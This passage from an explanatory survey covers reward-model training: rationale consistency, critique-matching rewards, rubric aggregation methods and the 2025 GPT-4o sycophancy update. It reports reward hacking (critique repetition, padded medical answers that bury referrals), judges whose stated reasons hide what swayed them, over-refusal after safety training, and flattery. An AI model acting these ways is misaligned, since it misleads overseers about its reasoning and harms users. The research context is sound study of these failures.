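Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure called *rationale consistency*, the share of human evaluators' reasons that a model's own reasons recover. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, used 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each comparison into separate points, keeping specific faults and dropping vague, duplicate or contradictory remarks. Each comparison ended up with three to seven points, and 4.4 on average. The model under test then lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model matches the two lists:

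$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H_n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $H_n$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $n$, and $s_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the model's reason $j$ covers human reason $i$. The pairing $\pi$ uses each reason at most once, so one broad reason can't count as several specific ones. The measure is a form of recall. Because the model can give only five reasons, even a perfect model can recover at most 71% of seven human reasons.

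In one example, a user asks for advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, all prefer answer B.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | recovered |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
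| A exceeds 100 characters | missed | recovered |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | recovered |

So o3 scores 3 out of 4 and o3-mini scores 0. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters. It relied on the heading instead of checking the length. A policy trained against such a judge could earn rewards by stating that it had met a limit, whether or not it had.

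Across 19 models, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 and almost 50% less consistent. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but was much less consistent. The best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so 0.4 is not the limit for current models. It is also hard to judge how low 0.4 is without a human baseline. If another expert would recover only half of the points on the list, the best models were already close to human performance.

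The scores hardly depend on which language model does the matching. Results from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 had an $R^2$ of 0.983 and typically differed by 0.006. Model rankings were also reasonably consistent on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These checks show that the measurement is repeatable, but they don't test whether the human lists contain all the good reasons.

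### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

To train on the same information, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The second formula is average precision, where $H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match. In the advertising example, a model that picks B and matches a human reason with each of its first three would receive a reward of 0.75. A model that picks B for o3-mini's reasons would receive 0, the same as one that picks A. The product can also give different rewards to rollouts that all have the correct verdict. With verdict-only training,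 such a group would produce no update.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 with each reward, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. They tested the models on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which requires harder judgements about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model and test | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
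| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

They also trained policies with the two larger reward models and tested these policies on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1% with the multiplied reward and 62.0% with the verdict-only one, a difference well outside the margins of error. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins.

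Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3, while the multiplied reward raised it to 0.372. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, verdict-only training lowered it from 0.239 to 0.168. The multiplied reward raised it only to 0.253, so its main effect there was to prevent a decline. One symptom of the decline under verdict-only training was that reasons praising one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of all reasons. The multiplied reward nearly eliminated such reasons, partly because the human lists contain only specific faults, which a generic compliment can seldom match.

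### Most comparisons have no written reasons

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues had critiques for 36,255 of their 164,062 training comparisons, and all of those critiques came from HelpSteer3.

They first tested automatic ways of checking a critique on 49 hand-labelled examples. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a critique was correct, it agreed with the hand label 73% of the time. Having it compare the critique with the main points of a human critique raised agreement to 92%. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. Each example changes the agreement rate by about two percentage points, but the gains are large enough to suggest that even a modest checker is useful when it has a human critique for comparison.

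Their reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and $1+\lambda$ for a correct one whose critique is similar enough to the human's. They measure similarity with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match. Recall had agreed slightly better with the hand labels when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when they trained on recall, the reward model learned to write a large number of critiques, which made it more likely that some would match. F1 penalises this, but in long runs the model learned to exploit the reward by repeating the same critique, so the researchers told the checker to look for repetition.

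An auxiliary model called MetaRM, trained on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, which have human critiques, supplies rewards for comparisons that don't. It takes the prompt, both answers and the reward model's critique, and predicts the reward that critique would have received if checked against a human one. Because the reward model's critiques change during training, MetaRM keeps training alongside it. In a smaller experiment that hid half of HelpSteer3's critiques, using MetaRM for the hidden half worked about as well as using all the human critiques. Rewarding critiques on one half and only verdicts on the other did worse than ignoring critiques, perhaps because the two halves then used inconsistent reward scales.

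Critique rewards improved the 7-billion-parameter reward model on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with critique rewards and 61.6% without, but the seven scores with critique rewards average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. The extra checking made each training step 26% slower.

The effect on a trained policy looked larger, but its size depended on which model judged the answers. On Arena Hard v2, the policy trained with critique rewards beat the verdict-only one by 52% to 39% on average, and most of the rest were ties. The margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge but less than 6 with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its advantage.

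### R-Align and the policies it trains

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models with similar accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When they trained a policy with each model, rewards rose in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent tests, while the other kept improving.

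R-Align rewards a verdict only if it is correct and a checker finds that the model's reasons identify the decisive points in a reference explanation. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference by merging the annotators' comments. Most of the other training data had only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro was told which answer had won and asked to explain why, falling back on minor factors such as tone if there was no material difference. Some reference reasons may therefore be rationalisations of a label, and part of R-Align's benefit could come from teaching a small model the points a much stronger model identified, rather than from preserving the evaluators' reasons.

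The three methods differ in how they treat a correct verdict with unmatched reasons:

| Reward | Wrong verdict | Correct, reasons don't match | Correct, reasons match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | up to 1 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| R-Align | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Giving zero for unmatched reasons removes any reward for guessing. However, if the reference is incomplete, a correct verdict with good reasons that the reference lacks scores no better than a wrong one. A bonus for matching reasons is safer when developers don't fully trust their references.

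With Qwen3-14B, verdict-only training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align reached 76.3% accuracy and cut that share to 29.2%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, verdict-only training lowered the share slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks beforehand:

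| Reward model's training | Policy average, 8B reward model | Policy average, 14B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Verdict-only training barely improved the policy, and R-Align added about two points. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation. With the 8B reward model, R-Align's policy scored 26.9 on a test of precise instruction-following, below the verdict-only policy's 30.3.

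The policy is never given the reasons. It receives +1 if the reward model ranks its answer above a reference answer and −1 otherwise, so the reasons can help only by improving the reward model's verdicts. Training a policy directly on feedback text is a separate approach.

Lai and colleagues also report that policy performance correlates at 0.947 with how often a reward model gives a correct verdict on HelpSteer3 for reasons that match the evaluators', but at only 0.366 with accuracy. That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six reward models in the table above, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81 respectively. Checking reasons evidently helps to catch a reward model that will ruin a policy, but whether it ranks other reward models much better than accuracy does is less clear.

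The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the checker and the reference. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found mismatched reasons behind 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, compared with the 26.1% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, at 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and did the checking.

### Learning from the preferred answer

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) get more detailed feedback from ordinary comparisons, without written reasons. They train their reward model to output the preferred answer whether its input is the rejected answer or the preferred one. During policy training, each token gets +1 until the policy's answer departs from what the reward model would output. After that, tokens that the reward model wouldn't have output get −1 and the rest get 0.

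On a safety dataset, standard training with a scalar reward taught a 2-billion-parameter policy to refuse too often, and its helpfulness score fell from −3.45 to −9.57. With the token rewards, the score fell only to −4.14, and the policy was also safer. Summing the token rewards into one score per answer removed nearly all of the helpfulness benefit, with the score falling to −9.16.

This method preserves the differences between two answers but doesn't identify which differences mattered. If the preferred medical answer corrects a dose and drops a friendly greeting, the reward model learns to reward both changes.

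### Valid reasons that no evaluator gave

A model can notice a real fault that none of the annotators mentioned. Under rationale consistency, this earns nothing and uses up one of the model's five reasons. In training, it can reduce the reward. Suppose that a model's first three reasons match three of four human ones, for an average precision of 0.75. If it puts a valid but unlisted reason first, the reward falls to

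$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 0.48$$

The score would not drop if the extra reason came last, so the formula trains the model to start with the reasons annotators usually give. It also never penalises a longer list. *EnGRICH* (2026), a newer method for training on human critiques, uses F1 for evaluation. F1 discourages long lists, but it also penalises a valid reason that annotators didn't list, wherever the model puts it.

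Splitting the comments into points can create such cases. In one HelpSteer3 comparison, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 dropped the remark because it didn't criticise either answer. When GPT-5 later judged the same comparison, it objected that one answer had turned to Geoffrey Howe without considering Douglas Hurd. The objection was reasonable, but the remark it could have matched had been dropped.

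Lai and colleagues accept that one verdict can have several valid justifications, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their check. The low failure rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both about 12% with extended reasoning) support this argument, but Gemini's rate does not, for the reason already given.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, use no reference explanations. Their method, DeCert, scores a set of reasons on whether the two answers support each claim, whether the reasons cover the important differences, and whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the geometric mean of these three scores, so a very low score on one drags down the total. They sampled several judgements of the same comparison and, where all the verdicts were correct, trained the reward model to prefer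 the best-justified judgement over the worst.

Although DeCert never uses human explanations, it raised average precision against the human lists from 0.206 to 0.262. Without the pairs in which both verdicts were correct, the score reached only 0.221. So rewarding well-supported reasons brought the model's reasons closer to human ones. DeCert still needs a list of important differences, which a language model writes. A valid reason missing from that list earns no credit for coverage, though it doesn't count as an error.

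### Reasons that come after the choice

The reasons people give for a choice may not be what led to it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed the swap 91% of the time, and many then defended the answer they had rejected. One praised it as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors.

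This is a serious reason not to take explanations at face value, but the conditions made swaps easy to miss. Participants could no longer see both answers, and they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. An explanation can also be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. If an advertisement omits the product's name, a reward model should learn to detect that, even if the annotator chose the other answer because it was shorter. The larger problem is that the annotator never mentions length, so the written reasons don't show that the label partly reflects it.

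Models that judge answers also give explanations that leave out what influenced their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which answers carried false labels, such as a date (1950 or 2025) or a type of author (human or AI). The labels shifted the judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them and cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found similar rationalising when models judged summaries, but it reports no confidence intervals.

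Matching human reasons doesn't solve this, because a reward model could pick the winner from a superficial cue, then list the faults an expert would mention, and still earn the full reward under any of these methods. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons, which shows how loosely the two can be connected. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on general reasoning tasks, training on final answers improved accuracy but did not reliably increase the influence of the written reasoning on the answer. Adding a reward for that influence increased it without reducing accuracy.

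Sun and colleagues tested whether a reward model's reasons respond to the evidence by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important difference changed. After their training, a Llama reward model updated its reasons to match the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. The reasons therefore respond to the evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show they reflect how the model reaches its verdict.

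Testing whether a model's reasons affect its verdict requires changing the reasons while keeping both answers the same. A developer could replace the model's main reason with a true but minor point in favour of the other answer, then let the model continue to a verdict. A false reason would be a poor test, because a good model should reject it. If such changes almost never affect the verdict, the model has probably already decided before it writes its reasons.

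## Combining criterion scores into one reward

A judge that applies a rubric produces a list of verdicts, but GRPO needs one number for each rollout. Developers choose the rule that turns the list into a number, and their choice can change which answers training reinforces, even when the rubric and the verdicts are the same.

Developers usually combine criterion scores with a weighted sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this *explicit aggregation*, where a judge checks each criterion separately and a fixed formula adds up the verdicts. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall rating. Developers can also group criteria so that a group earns credit only if all its criteria are met, or set each criterion's weight from estimates of how difficult it is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones.

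### Sums and groups in the medical example

In the medical example, all four rollouts include the main recommendation but omit when to seek urgent care. A is correct but long-winded, B is concise but wrong, C is correct and concise, and D is wrong and long-winded. The table gives each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets, under a plain sum and under two groupings. A group has the combined weight of its criteria, and criteria outside the group still count separately.

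| Rollout | Plain sum | Correct and recommendation must both hold | Correct, recommendation and urgent care must all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (+0.45) | 0 (−1) |
| B | 0.50 (0) | 0.25 (−0.45) | 0.25 (+1) |
| C | 0.75 (+1.41) | 0.75 (+1.34) | 0.25 (+1) |
| D | 0.25 (−1.41) | 0 (−1.34) | 0 (−1) |

The smaller group breaks the tie between A and B in favour of A, the correct answer, because B no longer earns anything for its recommendation. If urgent care is added to the group, no rollout passes the group, so concision alone determines the reward. The update then reinforces B, which is wrong, as strongly as C, and suppresses A. With all four criteria in one group, every rollout would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. A strict group helps only if the policy can already pass it some of the time.

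Penalties, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", also need a scoring rule. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each penalty an answer avoids, so even an empty answer earns something. Other developers subtract points for each penalty and set negative totals to zero. Before that cut-off, the two totals for a single prompt differ only by a constant and a change of scale, which GRPO removes. The cut-off gives all answers with negative totals the same score, even if some are much worse than others.

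### One overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared explicit and implicit aggregation. Language models used reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The explicit version gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. In the implicit version, the judge was given all the criteria and labels together and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

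The first version of the paper reports these scores on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Model that wrote the training rubrics | Weighted sum | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| o3-mini | 25.6% | 31.1% |

The overall rating did better than the weighted sum with both sets of rubrics. It also depended less on who wrote them. Switching to o3-mini's rubrics lowered results by 4.2 points with the weighted sum and by less than one point with the overall rating. A judge that reads the whole list can perhaps discount a badly written criterion, while a formula gives it full weight. But the two versions differ in several ways, including the weights and the number of possible rewards, and the researchers picked the explicit weights by hand. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune, though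 easier to interpret.

Overall ratings also require fewer judgements. With 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, judging each criterion separately takes about 120 judgements per prompt, while overall ratings take 16. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses implicit aggregation to avoid the separate calls. However, the judge then doesn't record a score for each criterion. If rewards rise during training, a developer can't tell which criteria improved without judging the answers again. The judge's general impression of an answer can also affect the rating, like the halo effect among annotators.

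### What a sum pays for

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is a weighted average of the policy's chances of meeting each criterion. If two criteria have equal weight, raising the chance of meeting either by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the expected reward, however difficult that is. A model can easily add a reminder to drink fluids, but deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack. An answer can therefore make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones.

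*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this in medicine. Before rubric training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a summed reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Any developer can run this check on a new rubric for far less than a training run costs.

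They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on the sum. Its HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for *appropriateness*, based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One such criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user mentioned only that a baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

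Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's combined weight. Suppose that the policy complies with criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other criteria. A small increase in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

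$$v_k \prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

where $v_k$ is the group's share of the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the same group.

Suppose the policy meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. Improving the third raises the expected reward in proportion to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while improving either of the others raises it in proportion to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The same improvement therefore raises the reward 4.5 times as much when made on the weakest criterion. But if the policy meets each criterion only 10% of the time, each of these factors is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and there is almost no incentive to improve any of them.

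Each group also has a *failure clause*. If an answer meets this condition, for example by delaying urgent care, it gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. The judge reads a rewritten description of the group and returns one verdict for it.

The controlled comparison held the prompts and the training algorithm fixed. Each trained policy's score is an average over three runs:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
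|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria word for word, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria word for word, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only the aggregation recovered about nine to eleven of the 28 lost points, while shortening the answers recovered one. The strict rule that every criterion must hold doesn't seem to explain the gain, since partial credit and an overall rating did just as well. None of the better rewards scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. An overall rating is much simpler to set up than ProRubric, and in medicine it looks like an equally good choice.

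None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to adding scores across groups, which still rewards extra material. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with only one group scored no higher. Fine-tuning on the example answers supplied with the same rubrics, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so training on this data doesn't have to lower appropriateness.

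A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria or rating them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Gaps in the rubric and judge errors can also make a reward misleading under any aggregation rule.

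A large enough weight also prevents compensation, as the weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 do for correctness in the medical example. Milder reweighting may not be enough, since a reweighted sum in the same experiments scored 25.3 on appropriateness.

### Estimating what each verdict reveals

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with *item response theory*, the statistics behind many standardised tests. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats each rollout as a student with an unknown quality $z_i$ and each criterion as a question. The chance that rollout $i$ passes criterion $j$ is

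$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j (z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of passing. The *discrimination* $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality, so a criterion with a discrimination near zero says almost nothing about which rollout is better.

A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the quality that best explains all of a rollout's verdicts, given a prior assumption that most rollouts are near average:

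$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P\big(\text{verdict}_{ij} \mid z\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

Here $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of quality under that assumption. Rollouts A and B would no longer have to tie. If two criteria are about equally difficult, the one with higher discrimination counts for more, so A would beat B if correctness separated rollouts better than concision did. If their discriminations are equal, a surprising verdict, such as a pass on a criterion that rollouts of similar quality usually fail, counts for more.

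Averaged over four sets of rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter policy satisfied 71.0% of criteria before training, 73.4% after training on summed points and 75.1% after training with the new reward. The gain over summed points was larger on harder criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight difficulty bands for medicine and science. But the average gain disappeared on the other two policies, where the new reward scored 0.2 points lower than summed points on one and 0.1 points higher on the other. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7-point gain on the first policy could partly reflect luck.

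All three policies gave shorter answers than policies trained on summed points. The median answer length, averaged over the datasets, was 10.6% to 47.9% lower. That is encouraging because sum-trained medical answers became so long in the ProRubric experiments, although Yazdani and colleagues didn't measure appropriateness in the same way.

The same model can also reduce the amount of judging by selecting the criteria that would be most informative about the current rollouts. When only half the criteria were judged, the policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. Training steps in medicine and science took 23.5% to 28.7% less time than with full judging.

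The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality and that the verdicts are independent given that quality. The fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and most of the remaining redundancy was between criteria with similar wording. The model cannot properly represent a concision criterion if longer answers meet more of the other criteria. The chance of being concise would then fall as the estimated quality rises, but the model requires every criterion's discrimination to be positive.

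How well a criterion discriminates also doesn't show how important it is. The reward doesn't use the points that the rubric's writer assigned, so a developer who gives urgent-care advice the highest weight has no guarantee that that criterion will influence training. The method therefore suits rubrics that break one skill into steps better than rubrics that trade off competing goals.

### The case for a single total

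A policy has to favour some answers over others, and any rule for doing so implies trade-offs. If the developer does not specify how much concision is worth relative to accuracy, the judge or the training algorithm will determine it. A weighted sum at least makes the trade-offs explicit. It also always gives a higher reward when an answer improves on one positively weighted criterion and stays the same on the rest. With a strict group, fixing only one of two faults does not raise the reward.

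Policies trained on sums do improve in many respects. Bhattarai and colleagues used a plain weighted sum, and their policy improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to its training documents. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the sum raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, compared with 46.9 for ProRubric. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) adjusted summed verdicts for partial credit and rubric complexity in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. Accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 36.2% for the original model to 50.2%, but the training also included supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to the adjustment alone.

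Averaging also reduces noise, and Bhattarai and colleagues give a formula for any set of weights. If each criterion's score contains an independent random error with a mean of zero and variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the error in the weighted average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective number of criteria*. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give only 2.6, so protecting correctness from compensation reduces the averaging by about a third. Moderately uneven weights reduce it much less. For instance, the label weights in a seven-criterion example rubric from Gunjal and colleagues give an effective number of 6.4.

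The independence assumption matters a lot. If shared errors give every pair of criteria a correlation of 0.3, ten equally weighted criteria are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 3.3. The assumption that errors average to zero is also doubtful for yes/no verdicts, because an error on a satisfied criterion can only lower the score.

Averaging can also hide the failure that matters most. Going from 4 to 16 equally weighted criteria halves the typical error in the average, which makes broad differences in quality easier to detect. But it also cuts each criterion's contribution to a quarter of what it was, so a single critical omission is harder to detect.

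Strict groups, which fail if any criterion fails, are more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails each satisfied criterion 5% of the time, independently, a perfect answer loses 5% of its reward on average when the scores are summed, but it fails a strict group of five criteria about 23% of the time. ProRubric's judge avoids compounding errors by giving one verdict per group.

The best rule for combining noisy verdicts depends on which verdicts are wrong. Yazdani and colleagues corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean criterion scores. Their method, with its parameters fitted to each rubric, did 1.3 to 5.1 points better than the plain share of criteria met when the errors affected only some criteria. It did 0.8 to 1.2 points worse when random errors affected all criteria or when the judge was lenient toward long answers.

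### Equal weights with unequal influence

Some judges report how confident they are that an answer meets a criterion instead of giving a yes/no verdict. The weights in the formula then no longer show how much each criterion counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *reward gain* as

$$\Delta_k = m_k^{\text{met}} - m_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

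where $m_k^{\text{met}}$ is the judge's average score for answers that truly meet criterion $k$, and $m_k^{\text{unmet}}$ is its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence on the expected reward is $w_k \Delta_k$.

Concision is easier to check than medical accuracy. Suppose that a judge gives 0.95 to concise answers and 0.05 to long ones, but only 0.6 to correct answers and 0.4 to wrong ones. With equal weights, answer A, which is correct but long, scores 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 on these two criteria, and answer B, which is wrong but concise, scores 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35. The wrong answer scores more than twice as high, even though the judge favours the better answer on every criterion.

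Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. With a Mistral-7B judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's score. Unequal gains can also help by giving more influence to criteria that the judge can assess reliably.

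They did find that mistakes were concentrated where unequal gains worked against the better answer. The judge's scores ranked 86.4% of those pairs correctly, compared with 99.0% of the pairs where unequal gains favoured the better answer. To address this, they limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers, basing the limits on the scores in the current group of rollouts. This gave the best rankings among the methods they compared. Another option is to normalise each reward separately before adding them. However, their test treats all criteria as equally important and counts a pair only if one answer meets more criteria than the other, so it leaves out ties like A and B, where the judge's confidence alone determines which answer scores higher.

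### A reward signal added to GPT-4o

The same problem can arise when developers combine whole reward signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice and relative weights of these signals shape a model's behaviour.

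The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Adding predicted user approval to the reward could make a flattering answer outscore a frank one, even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the frank answer still has the higher total, 0.92 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 1.00.

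OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company published neither the weights nor a test with the new signal removed. The case is therefore good evidence that combining separately tested changes can go wrong, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause. Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy.

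## Training for objectives whose weights can change

Training with fixed objective weights builds those weights into the policy. Suppose a developer gives accuracy and concision equal weight and trains a medical chatbot on the total. A doctor who wants every caveat and a patient who wants two sentences get the same compromise. The developer can't tell from the trained policy how it would have answered under other weights, and has to train again to find out. ArmoRM's gate adapts the weights to the prompt but not to the person asking, so it doesn't solve this problem. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object in *Rewarded soups* that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers. Several methods postpone that decision by keeping the objectives separate for longer.

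### The Pareto front

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available policy can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. The *Pareto front* is the set of scores that such policies achieve. With two objectives it is usually a curve, and each point on it is a different trade-off.

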